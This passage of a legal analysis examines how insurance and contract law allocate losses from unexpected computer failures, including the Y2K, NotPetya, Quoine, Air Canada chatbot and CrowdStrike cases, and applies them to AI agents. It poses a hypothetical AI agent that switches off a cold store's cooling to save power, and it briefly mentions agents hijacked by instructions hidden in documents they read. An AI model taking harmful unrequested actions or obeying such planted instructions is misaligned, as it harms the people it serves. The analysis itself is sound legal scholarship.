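Some organisations asked their property insurers to pay for the repairs. The American telephone company GTE, whose repairs cost about $350 million, held all-risk policies sold in 1996 and 1997. The policies treated data corruption as physical damage and reimbursed reasonable steps to prevent an insured loss. GTE argued that its repairs were such steps.

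GTE had known about the fault before it bought the policies. One of its companies had published a report called *Algorithmic Anarchy* in December 1994. The insurers argued that the costs were therefore not fortuitous when the policies began. Cozen O'Connor's *Y2K the First Party Property Perspective* noted that fortuity looked like a strong defence to year-2000 property claims "at first blush".

In *GTE Corporation v. Allendale Mutual Insurance Company* (2004), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled for the insurers because of two exclusions in the policies. One excluded the cost of correcting a defective design, and the other excluded inherent vice, a quality within the property that causes the property's own damage. The court did not rely on the fortuity argument, which Judge Michael Chertoff listed in a footnote among the issues it did not need to examine.

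GTE replied that two-digit years had been the industry's best practice. Chertoff accepted that this might matter in a product liability suit but said it did not matter in a dispute over this policy. The software had done what its designers specified, and the specification had a shortcoming. GTE also called the threat external, because its systems exchanged data with other companies' computers. Chertoff compared this to blaming the road when a badly designed car loses its tyres at 10 miles an hour.

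Both exclusions had exceptions for resulting damage, but the court limited these to damage to property separate from the defective system. If a date fault disabled a building's fire protection and the building burned down, the insurer would pay for the building but not for new software. On this reasoning, the cold store's property insurer would not pay to correct the AI agent, but the design exclusion might not bar a claim for the food. The lost sales would be harder to recover, because Chertoff held that GTE's business interruption cover required damage from an insured cause.

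The Washington Court of Appeals had reached a similar result in *Port of Seattle v. Lexington Insurance* (2002). The Port had started work on its date problem in the early to mid-1990s, before the 1997 and 1998 policies it claimed under, but Judge Agid still described its loss as fortuitous. The Port lost because of the inherent vice exclusion, and because the policies did not cover the cost of preventing losses that would occur after they expired. The court also rejected its claim under the computer virus cover, because a two-digit date cannot copy itself into other programs. Neither this court nor the Third Circuit ruled for the insurers on the ground that the failure had been widely foreseen.

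GTE also argued that its insurers would not have asked for year-2000 exclusions in 1998 and 1999 if the old wording already excluded the loss. The court rejected this argument because it found the old wording clear, and the letters did not support GTE's account of the requests anyway. Businesses with older policies are likely to make the same argument when their insurers add AI exclusions. The argument should be stronger where the older policy has no exclusion that plainly fits the loss.

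### Data exclusions and silent cover

After 2000, insurers wrote exclusions for other computer losses. Underwriters in the Lloyd's of London insurance market could attach an endorsement, NMA 2914, that removed cover for lost or corrupted data but still covered physical damage from a fire or explosion that followed. ISO's general liability form came to exclude damages for lost, corrupted or inaccessible data. ISO then offered that cover in a separate form, which pays when a business becomes legally liable for the loss of electronic data, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Electronic Data Liability Coverage Form* (2015).

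The *Institute Cyber Attack Exclusion Clause* (2003), usually called CL 380, was narrower. It excluded losses from the use of a computer "as a means for inflicting harm", which describes an attack but not an ordinary malfunction. The exclusion would probably not apply to the cold store either, because nobody used the agent to inflict harm.

Even with these clauses, many policies neither expressly covered nor expressly excluded cyber losses. Insurers call the resulting exposure "silent cyber". It was hard to measure, partly because Lloyd's had told underwriters to record a policy under its main class of business if it covered cyber-attacks only because it did not exclude them.

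The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, took up the problem before the largest losses occurred. Its consultation paper, *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2016), included only attacks in its definition of the risk. The final statement of the same title (2017) added accidents, including lost data and "accidental acts or omissions". The PRA expected insurers to reduce their unintended exposure, but let them choose whether to cover the risk openly and charge for it, cap it or exclude it. It also expected them to test their finances against events as rare as one in 200 years, including losses that spread through shared cloud services.

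Insurers surveyed by the PRA in 2018 attributed their slow progress on silent cyber to difficult market conditions and pressure from brokers, according to Intelligent Insurer's *PRA sets out plans for regulating 'silent cyber' in 2019* (2019). That is plausible, since an insurer that adds an exclusion when its competitors do not offers customers less cover than they can get elsewhere.

Lloyd's (2019) therefore required every policy in its market that covered a customer's own property and began on or after 1 January 2020 to say whether it covered cyber losses. Liability insurance and reinsurance were to follow in 2020 and 2021. Lloyd's adopted the PRA's broad definition, so a clause had to deal with accidents as well as attacks. NMA 2914 did not meet this requirement, but the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which drafts model clauses for underwriters there, kept it in its library for another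 five years, according to its *Withdrawal of NMA2914 and NMA2915* (2025).

Because the definition includes accidents, some policies written at Lloyd's since 2020 may already determine whether the insurer pays for an AI agent's mistake, even though they don't mention AI. Whether it pays would depend on which clause the underwriter chose. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber Clauses*, a table of its model wordings, lists some motor insurance clauses that exclude only malicious acts and another that excludes losses from software updates. If the same update caused two owners' vehicles to malfunction, one owner's insurer could therefore pay while the other's refused.

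### NotPetya

The attack that tested the older policies began on 27 June 2017. Intruders had broken into the Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, a program businesses used to send tax and invoice data to Ukraine's government. They had hidden back doors in the program's updates, which a server in Ukraine belonging to the drug company Merck fetched automatically. The malicious program, later named NotPetya, infected about 10,000 Merck machines within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes. It eventually reached more than 40,000, and Merck said the attack disrupted manufacturing, research and sales.

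NotPetya encrypted files and demanded a ransom, but its makers had not designed it to let victims recover their data, according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*. It spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft. It caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide.

Merck's share was over $1.4 billion, according to McGuireWoods (2024), a law firm. Its 26 all-risk property policies together provided up to $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible. Many of its insurers settled during the lawsuit. When the case reached the New Jersey Appellate Division (*Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company*, 2023), eight insurers were still contesting the claim, and $699,475,000 of cover remained in dispute.

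Merck's claim is only partly an example of silent cyber, though people often cite it as one. The policies expressly covered the "destruction, distortion or corruption" of data, in almost the same words as GTE's, and they covered interruptions caused by malicious acts aimed at Merck. They did not mention malware sent by a government. In 2017 they still had an exclusion for errors in recognising electronic dates, but that exclusion did not apply to NotPetya.

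### What counted as "hostile or warlike action"

The insurers relied on an exclusion for loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, armed forces, or their agents. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia very likely carried out the attack. The parties disputed this, and the courts never decided it.

The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit the attack. They argued that "hostile" meant unfriendly or showing a desire to harm, so the exclusion applied to any such act by a government. The exclusion's reference to peacetime supported their argument. Josephine Wolff's *How the NotPetya attack is reshaping cyber insurance* (Brookings) traces that wording to Pearl Harbor. Some life insurers had refused to pay for people killed there, and the families replied that the United States did not declare war until the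 next day. Insurers then extended their exclusions to hostile acts in peacetime.

Merck argued that it had never expected the exclusion to apply to a cyberattack. Specialists in international law supported Merck, telling the appeal court that "war" and "hostilities" had long meant armed force between states. A group of insurance law professors added that the insurers could have used existing clauses that excluded or limited cyber losses.

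The trial judge ruled for Merck on 6 December 2021, largely because of what a policyholder would reasonably have expected. Both sides knew that cyberattacks, including some by governments, were becoming more common, yet the insurers had used virtually the same language for many years. Merck could therefore assume that the exclusion was about "traditional forms of warfare". On this reasoning, foreseeability counted against the insurers because they had reason to mention such attacks in the exclusion and had not done so.

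The Appellate Division upheld the ruling on 1 May 2023. It began with the rule, common in American courts, that judges read insurance exclusions narrowly and resolve real doubts in the policyholder's favour. To explain the rule, it quoted an earlier case about a hijacked Pan Am airliner, in which the court said that experienced insurers should have expected courts to do this and set their premiums accordingly.

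The rule does not help a policyholder when the wording is clear. The judges cited a case in which an insurer avoided paying for a crane accident because the crane had been lifting more than its registered load. GTE had lost on the same principle. Chertoff also noted an argument that large, sophisticated companies should not benefit from narrow readings, but he did not have to decide it.

Applying the rule to Merck, the judges held that the exclusion required military action. It did not apply to an attack on a civilian company that supplied accounting software to other civilians, regardless of who carried it out. The law required the judges to prefer the narrowest meaning of "hostile", and excluding the loss would have stretched the word to its outer limit.

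The judges found support in earlier cases. One insurer did not have to pay for veterans' injuries from Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military used in Vietnam. Another won after a military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burned it. But in a 1922 case, war-risk insurance did not cover a collision between ships in a wartime convoy, because bad navigation caused it and the ships were on commercial business. The judges thought NotPetya also lacked a sufficient link to a military aim.

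The Agent Orange decision also explained that war exclusions exist because insurers base premiums on past experience, and the dangers of war are too large and uncertain to price that way. Wars are often foreseeable, so the exclusion does not depend on a war being unexpected. Insurers who say they cannot yet price AI risks are making a similar argument.

The appeal judges listed the policyholder's reasonable expectations among the principles that governed the case, but they relied mainly on the exclusion's wording and history. They declined to say which other cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. It could apply, for example, to an attack on a military contractor during a war.

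*What is Hostile or Warlike?*, by the law firm Kennedys, called the trial ruling wrong because it added an undefined idea of "traditional" warfare and ignored the word "hostile". The exclusion's wording gives this objection some support, because it mentions governments separately from armed forces, which suggests that a government might act with hostility without using armed forces. But an insurer can't defeat a claim just by showing that its reading of an exclusion is possible, and these insurers could have added a few words about cyberattacks at any renewal.

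The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear the insurers' appeal. The parties settled on confidential terms in January 2024, a few days before the argument (Insurance Journal, *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack*, 2024), so the court never ruled on the question.

### Mondelez

The snack company Mondelez said it lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops to NotPetya. It claimed $100 million under an all-risk property policy from Zurich. Zurich refused in June 2018, citing an exclusion with the same "hostile or warlike" wording. Zurich had somewhat better evidence than insurers usually have, because the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia had publicly blamed Russia that February.

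The case went to trial in Illinois in October 2022. According to Masters (2022), the jury was to decide whether the exclusion applied and how many times the policy's limit was available. The policy defined an occurrence as a "discrete event", and two separate releases of the malware had shut down two sets of servers. The same dispute could arise if one faulty AI model caused accidents at several sites, because a policyholder whose losses exceeded the limit for one event would want to count several.

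Mondelez and Zurich settled on 27 October, the day the two-week trial was due to close (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*). They did not disclose the terms.

### The war clauses of 2021

Insurers rewrote their war exclusions before any court had ruled on NotPetya. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion Clauses* (2021) introduced four model clauses for cyber policies on 25 November 2021, 11 days before the Merck trial ruling. The market still commonly used a war clause from 1938, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration*.

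The new clauses applied to a "cyber operation", meaning the use of a computer system by or for a state to disrupt or destroy information in another state. The first model excluded every such operation. The least strict, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2021), excluded three kinds:

- operations carried out in the course of a war
- retaliation between certain powers, such as Russia and the United States, that seriously harmed at least two of them
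- operations with a "major detrimental impact" on a state's security or defence, or on its functioning through the loss of essential services such as hospitals, banks or utilities

If the clause excluded an attack only because of its impact on a state, the insurer still had to cover computers outside any state that suffered that impact, which the clause called "bystanding" assets. The insurer had to prove who was behind an attack and, if the exclusion was based on impact, how badly the attack had damaged a state. The exclusion applied whether or not anyone had foreseen the attack.

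Attribution was the most contentious part of the exclusions. The main evidence was whether the government of the country where the damaged computer was located blamed another state for the attack. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible and did not have to pay. If the government took too long or declined to attribute the attack, the insurer had to prove who was responsible with other evidence. The law firm Bradley objected in *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) that the government attributing the attack might itself be the attacker.

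The Lloyd's Market Association changed this rule in 2023. Its *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, a revised version of the strictest clause, requires both sides to consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" they have. That evidence may include an official accusation, but the accusation no longer has priority. The burden of proof is unchanged. The revision is fairer to policyholders because the insurer can no longer withhold payment just because a government is still deliberating, but it also gives the parties more to argue about.

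### What Lloyd's required, and the separate product

In August 2022, Lloyd's told its syndicates to restrict cover for state-backed attacks in specialist cyber policies. The Record's *Merck settles with insurers who denied $700 million NotPetya claim* reported that syndicates had to exclude attacks linked to war and attacks that "significantly impair the ability of a state to function". Lloyd's was worried about accumulation risk, because one state's attack could harm thousands of policyholders at once.

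Underwriters responded with many different clauses, which Lloyd's sorted into types. Lloyd's *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) describes the main ones.

| Type | State-backed attack as part of a war | Other state-backed attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excluded | Excluded |
| 2 | Excluded | Excluded if it significantly impairs a state |
| 3 | Excluded | As type 2, but covered outside the impaired state |
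| 4 | Excluded only in the warring states | As type 3 |

A fifth type of clause used a different threshold, which was met only if a state responded with force and the attack had a broad effect on infrastructure. From July 2024, Lloyd's prohibited policies without a suitable clause, and from January 2025 it also prohibited type 4 clauses. A syndicate could still insure companies against attacks in a conventional war, but only through a clear and distinct grant of cover, such as a separate product, so someone had to choose that cover and set a price for it.

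The difference between types 3 and 4 could have been worth a great deal to Merck. Craig Dunn, a cyber specialist at the broker Aon, told The Record in 2022 that if Russia attacked a company operating in Ukraine and the United States, a clause based on impaired states would exclude the Ukrainian losses but cover the American ones. That is true of type 4, but types 1 to 3 and the LMA's fourth model exclude an attack carried out as part of a war wherever the damaged computers are. If Merck's policies had included one of those clauses, its lawyers would have argued over whether Russia was responsible and whether NotPetya was part of a war with Ukraine, and the meaning of "hostile" would have mattered much less.

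### Comparing AI failures with NotPetya and the year-2000 fault

Insurers do not have to lose in court before they exclude a risk, and a large disputed claim or pressure from a regulator can be enough. The PRA published its proposals on cyber risk seven months before NotPetya, and Lloyd's began requiring express wording before any judge had ruled on Merck's claim. Insurers could also sell specialist cyber policies well before 2017. The new wording and separate products therefore did not all follow from a surprise loss and a narrow judicial reading of the old exclusion.

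AI resembles cyber risk in several of these ways. Many older policies do not mention it, and a faulty update to a widely used model could reach thousands of businesses at once, as the M.E.Doc updates did. A court that follows *Merck* is unlikely to apply an older exclusion written for another risk to AI losses. Insurers therefore have good reason to write specific AI exclusions, as ISO later did.

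The war clauses are a poor model for most AI accidents because they depend on showing that a state carried out or directed the attack. When an AI agent makes a damaging mistake by itself, there is no attacker to identify. The parties are more likely to argue about whether the model, the instructions or the customer's settings caused the loss, and a government is unlikely to settle that question.

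For such accidents, the year-2000 cases may be the closer precedent. An insurer could argue that an agent that shuts down the cooling to save power is defectively designed, even if its developer followed the best practice of the time. The policyholder could answer that programmers chose to use two-digit dates, whereas nobody specified this behaviour. Attackers can also take over an agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a document it reads. Chertoff left open whether a computer virus would count as an external threat, so *GTE* does not settle whether the design exclusion would apply to an agent whose weakness caused harm only because somebody exploited it.

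## The first disputes over automated systems that acted unexpectedly, 2017 to 2024

About two months before NotPetya, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore suffered a costly computer failure that involved no attack. Two programs, each following its instructions, made 13 trades at about 250 times the market price. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), five judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether those trades were binding.

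### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Quoine ran an exchange where customers swapped one cryptocurrency for another. It also traded there itself, using a program that read prices on other exchanges and posted offers to buy and sell, so that customers always had someone to trade with. Quoine made about 98% of such trades on the exchange. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped posting new offers to trade bitcoin and ether. Over the next six days the old offers ran out.

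Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had been trading with borrowed ether. To check whether they could repay their loans, the exchange's software calculated the cost of buying the ether back at the prices then on offer. Hardly any normal offers were left, so the software calculated that they could not repay and closed their positions by buying ether for them at the best price available.

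That price came from B2C2, an English trading company whose own program set its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. The program's designer, Maxime Boonen, knew that it would stop if it had no offers, so he had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. On 19 April the fallback took effect, and B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market price, for 3,092 bitcoin.

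Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that nothing in its contract with B2C2 gave it that right.

### Whose state of mind counts

Quoine's main defence was that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 had known it. The law allows this defence only narrowly. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. The English judges held that a mistake undoes a contract only if it concerns one of the terms and the other side knows of the mistake. A buyer who is wrong about the surrounding circumstances is still bound, even if the seller notices and keeps quiet. Singapore's courts can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known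 of the mistake, but only if that side behaved unconscionably.

Fu's *Algorithmic Contracts* points out that these rules assume two people reaching an agreement. Nobody at B2C2 or Pulsar knew the trades were happening. Quoine asked the court to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor just before the deal, and argued that B2C2 would obviously have realised the price was a mistake. The majority called this "wholly artificial", since both sides had chosen to trade through programs and neither had bargained for a chance to check the results.

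The majority examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew and intended. Both programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and the judges could work backwards from the trades to what Boonen had in mind when he wrote the code. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a buyer. They would also have considered anything B2C2 learned between the programming and the trades. A trader who discovers that the other side is making a mistake, and leaves the program running to profit from it, cannot rely on its innocence when the code was written.

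Boonen had first set the fallback price at "a very high number", then cut it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. The trial judge accepted that he had chosen it mainly to keep the program running and had never thought there was a real possibility that anyone would pay it. The judge described the programming as opportunistic but not sinister. The majority agreed that no mistake invalidated the trades, so Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

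The majority accepted that "programmers are not expected to be prophets", but thought it enough for a programmer to have foreseen the type of mistake, without its details. The town of Greenock lost the flood case on a similarly broad description. But foresight alone would not have made B2C2 lose the trades, because Quoine also had to show that Boonen meant to exploit the mistake.

Quoine was therefore responsible for the unexpected outcome, which seems fair to the extent that its own forgotten update had started the trouble. The judge did not order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because the price had risen so much by the trial that he thought this would cause it substantial hardship. He left the damages to a later hearing.

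Lord Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and their circumstances, rather than what Boonen had in mind when he wrote the program. He believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong, and that Quoine should have been free to reverse the trades.

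The majority's rule gives traders more certainty, because a party that loses money cannot reopen its trades just because the price was strange. But the rule suits deterministic programs much better than AI agents. If an agent negotiates a price that nobody chose, its developer will nearly always be able to say truthfully that they had no such deal in mind, and the agent's user could keep a windfall that a human trader would have had to give back. This defence becomes stronger as systems become less predictable. The majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, so a later court could adopt something closer to Lord Mance's test for AI agents without contradicting it. In *Quoine*, the program's lack of autonomy probably helped B2C2, because a court could examine the reasons for one number in the code and find them innocent.

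### Air Canada's chatbot

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and a page the chatbot linked to stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets totalling C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the refund.

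Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

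Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which is carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. The airline had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and it had not shown why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers did not ask whether anyone at Air Canada could have foreseen this wrong answer. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the discounted price. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

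The Air Canada case supports only a modest conclusion about AI, although people often cite it as a ruling on the subject. The tribunal's decisions do not bind the courts. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the wrong answer may well have come from a script written by someone at the company. The airline also relied on terms in its tariff without producing them. A company that could prove a clear disclaimer, or show how it had tested its chatbot, would have a better defence on negligence. It would still be unlikely to persuade a court that the chatbot was responsible for its own answers, and greater autonomy would probably have made no difference to that argument. Air Canada had put the chatbot in front of customers, and it bore the loss from the unexpected answer.

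### The United Nations rule on unexpected actions

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Countries can copy the text into their own legislation. It applies to both deterministic and non-deterministic systems that form or perform contracts without a person having to review each step.

Article 7 determines who is bound. If the parties have not agreed on a procedure for deciding this, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, who may be different from the company that built or runs it. Nobody can disown an action solely because the outcome was unexpected. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that automated systems are tools with no will or legal personality of their own. Rivers gave Air Canada much the same answer.

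Article 8 then gives the user of a system a way out of some surprises. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side cannot rely on the system's action if both of these conditions are met:

- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this party did not expect it

The first condition is objective and applies at the time the system acts. Relevant facts include the type of transaction, usual trade practice and what the user had learned about how the system works. The second condition is met by either actual knowledge or a finding that a reasonable person in the same position would have known. The article covers programming errors, outside interference and surprising results from AI systems that work as designed.

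This rule would have brought the outcome of *Quoine* closer to Lord Mance's. Pulsar could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, and any trader who saw the price would have known that. The rule's test is the other party's knowledge, and it does not mention programmers. But B2C2 could have replied that none of its staff were watching when the trades happened, and that the word "irreversible" in the exchange's terms meant the parties had agreed otherwise. The rule would not have helped the airline in Moffatt's case, because a customer had no reason to doubt the chatbot.

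The cold store shows a possible difficulty with the article. According to UNCITRAL's guide, the article could defeat a claim for breach of contract based on an unexpected message from an automated system to a connected device. An agent's command to a cooling unit is such a message, so the maintenance firm could argue that it did not expect its agent to let food spoil and that the customer must have known this. The customer's best answer would be that its claim relies on the firm's broken promise to run the cooling properly, not on the command. Article 10 supports this answer because it prevents parties from escaping the consequences of breaking the law merely because they used an automated system, and UNCITRAL intended it to cover broken contracts too.

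Article 8 is optional. Countries already have law on mistake and force majeure, so the drafters doubted that a separate rule was necessary and feared that it might interfere with that law. They kept it in square brackets for states that want it.

No state appears to have enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's (2026) table of enactments, updated on 21 August, has no column for it, and a separate UNCITRAL (2026) report lists only older model laws among those that countries enacted in 2025. Businesses may adopt similar rules by contract sooner. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), drafted for the European Law Institute, builds partly on the Model Law, though the institute had not approved the May draft.

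### A faulty update on 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty file that, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. The file was meant to help CrowdStrike's Falcon program, which runs deep inside Windows, recognise new kinds of attack. Instead, it made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data when the program had received only 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the affected computers by hand, one at a time.

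The Falcon outage is a useful precedent for AI because a faulty update to a widely used model could spread just as fast. Falcon was not an AI agent, however, and it had not pursued a goal in an unexpected way.

Parametrix, which monitors and insures cloud services, made an early estimate of $5.4 billion in direct losses for those of America's 500 largest companies that depended on CrowdStrike, excluding Microsoft. It expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of this, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, because large companies had agreed to bear the first part of any loss and had bought limits that were low compared with what an outage could cost them. Another early estimate, from CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, put insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

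The two ranges are similar, although one covers large American companies and the other covers the whole cyber insurance market. Both are estimates from models rather than counts of claims, because the firms published them within about a week of the outage, before most businesses could have added up their losses. If Parametrix was even roughly right, most of the unexpected loss fell on CrowdStrike's customers, who had not caused the fault and were not insured against most of its cost.

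### Which cyber policies paid

A cyber policy that covered only attacks would not have paid for the CrowdStrike outage. Businesses needed system failure cover, which pays for income lost when computers stop working by accident. Some policies set a lower limit for failures at a supplier than for failures of the policyholder's own systems. CrowdStrike's customers could argue that the outage was either kind of failure, because a supplier's file had crashed their own computers.

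Even with the right cover, a policyholder could usually claim for lost income only if the interruption outlasted a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours. A company with a 12-hour waiting period that restored its computers in 10 hours would have received nothing. Waiting periods therefore excluded many shorter interruptions and concentrated claims among companies that recovered slowly.

An earlier dispute over system failure cover arose from a computer failure at Southwest Airlines in July 2016, which disrupted the journeys of about 475,000 customers. The airline gave many of them refunds, vouchers and other compensation. Liberty, one of its insurers, had agreed to pay up to $10 million once the airline's losses passed $50 million. Liberty argued that many of these payments were voluntary and therefore not covered, so the covered losses had never reached $50 million. The Fifth Circuit rejected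 that reasoning in January 2024, six months before the CrowdStrike outage. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* reports that the trial court sided with Southwest in January 2026, reading the policy to cover costs that the airline would not have had "but for" the failure.

United Airlines has had a similar dispute over the CrowdStrike outage. Large companies often buy cyber insurance in layers from several insurers. United says seven of its insurers paid but one, Homesite, refused to pay its $5 million share, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports Homesite's response that third parties have already compensated the airline in full.

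Both disputes are about how much the airlines lost and who has already paid for it, not whether anybody could have foreseen the failure. System failure cover expressly includes accidental outages, so a surprising cause matters much less than the waiting period, the limit and the definition of loss.

### Delays within the airline's control

The US Department of Transportation classed the delays as "controllable", according to the encyclopaedia article *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*. This put the burden of the delays on the airlines, because the large American airlines had promised meals, and in most cases hotel rooms, to passengers delayed by something within the airline's control, but not to those delayed by bad weather.

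An airline had chosen the supplier and could decide how many staff and spare systems to keep for a breakdown, while its passengers could do neither. The airline could still reasonably object that it had no control over a file that another company sent out overnight. The department's view resembles the old rule for common carriers, which made them liable for losses caused by people even if the carriers had been careful.

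Delta was by far the hardest hit of the American airlines. It cancelled about 7,000 flights, and its disruption lasted well into the following week. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed the slow recovery on Delta's outdated computer systems and its refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. The department also opened an investigation into Delta, which it had closed by June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

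Passengers have had more success against Delta than against CrowdStrike. Jones reported in The Register that a federal judge had allowed part of a class action against Delta to continue, including claims over unpaid refunds and claims under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that does not require passengers to prove the airline was negligent. Passengers who sued CrowdStrike lost because a trial judge in Texas held that federal airline law barred their claims. The Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the result on 20 May without giving reasons.

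### Delta v CrowdStrike

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, claiming about $500 million. In the main ruling so far, on 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed the airline to pursue much of its case, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The surviving claims include gross negligence, which in Georgia means failing to take even slight care, and computer trespass, because Delta alleges that CrowdStrike installed an unauthorised back door in Delta's systems. The judge dismissed other claims, including product liability.

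The gross negligence claim depends on testing. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike sent the file to everyone at once instead of in stages, and that it would have found the error by testing the file on one computer first. Ellerbe also noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly admitted that the company did something "horribly wrong". Delta still has to prove its allegations, but AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes her explanation that they were enough under the lenient standard for this early stage.

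Autonomy could change the result in a later case. CrowdStrike can hardly argue that the crash was unforeseeable if a test on one machine would have produced it. An AI agent that misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks could pass that test and many like it before causing a loss. A claimant would then have to show that a careful developer would have run more tests or watched the agent more closely after release, which is harder than showing that a company skipped an obvious check. Releasing a new version to a few customers first would still be sensible in both cases, because it limits the damage from faults that testing misses.

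Even if Delta proves gross negligence, it may recover only a small part of its loss. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge pointed to a cap on damages in the companies' contract, and CrowdStrike's lawyer has predicted an award under $10 million. If that prediction is right, Delta and any insurers that paid its claims will bear nearly all of a loss that began with CrowdStrike's mistake.

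## Whether negligence and product liability law treat harm by autonomous AI as foreseeable

A liability insurer pays damages only when its policyholder owes them, so a claim over an AI agent's mistake depends first on whether the developer or deployer is liable. In a negligence case, that can depend on how the court describes the accident.

### Broad and narrow descriptions of the same accident

The same harm can be accurately described in broad or narrow terms, and the choice can determine whether it counts as foreseeable. Lawyers call this the level-of-generality problem. Suppose an AI agent switches off the cooling at a cold store to save power. A claimant would describe this broadly, as an AI agent taking a harmful action, which makes almost any harm foreseeable. A defendant would include the specific store, night and reason, and almost no harm is foreseeable in that much detail.

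Judges have often described the harm fairly broadly when deciding whether it was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy was playing there when a lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords ruled for the boy because burns from an unguarded lamp were foreseeable, even though nobody would have expected an explosion. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while the taxi was being moved away. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

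These cases help people whom an AI agent injures in a way that nobody had imagined. But they involved dangers that everyone knew about, such as lamps burning people and damaged walls dropping stones. With an agent like the one at the cold store, the parties may disagree about what the familiar danger is.

### Duty, breach and proximate cause

American courts consider foreseeability at three stages of a negligence case, and a narrow description can defeat the claim at each of them.

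| Stage | Who usually decides | What the court asks | Developer's narrow argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Judge | Did the defendant owe this claimant any care? | Nobody could expect this agent to endanger this person |
| Breach | Jury | Did the defendant take reasonable precautions against foreseeable risks? | No sensible test would have revealed this behaviour |
| Proximate cause | Jury | Was the injury of the same general kind as the risk that made the conduct careless? | The chain of events was too strange |

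The best-known dispute about duty is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard caused a passenger's package of fireworks to fall and explode, and the accident injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because she was outside the foreseeable zone of danger. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to everyone else, and that a jury should consider foreseeability when deciding proximate cause.

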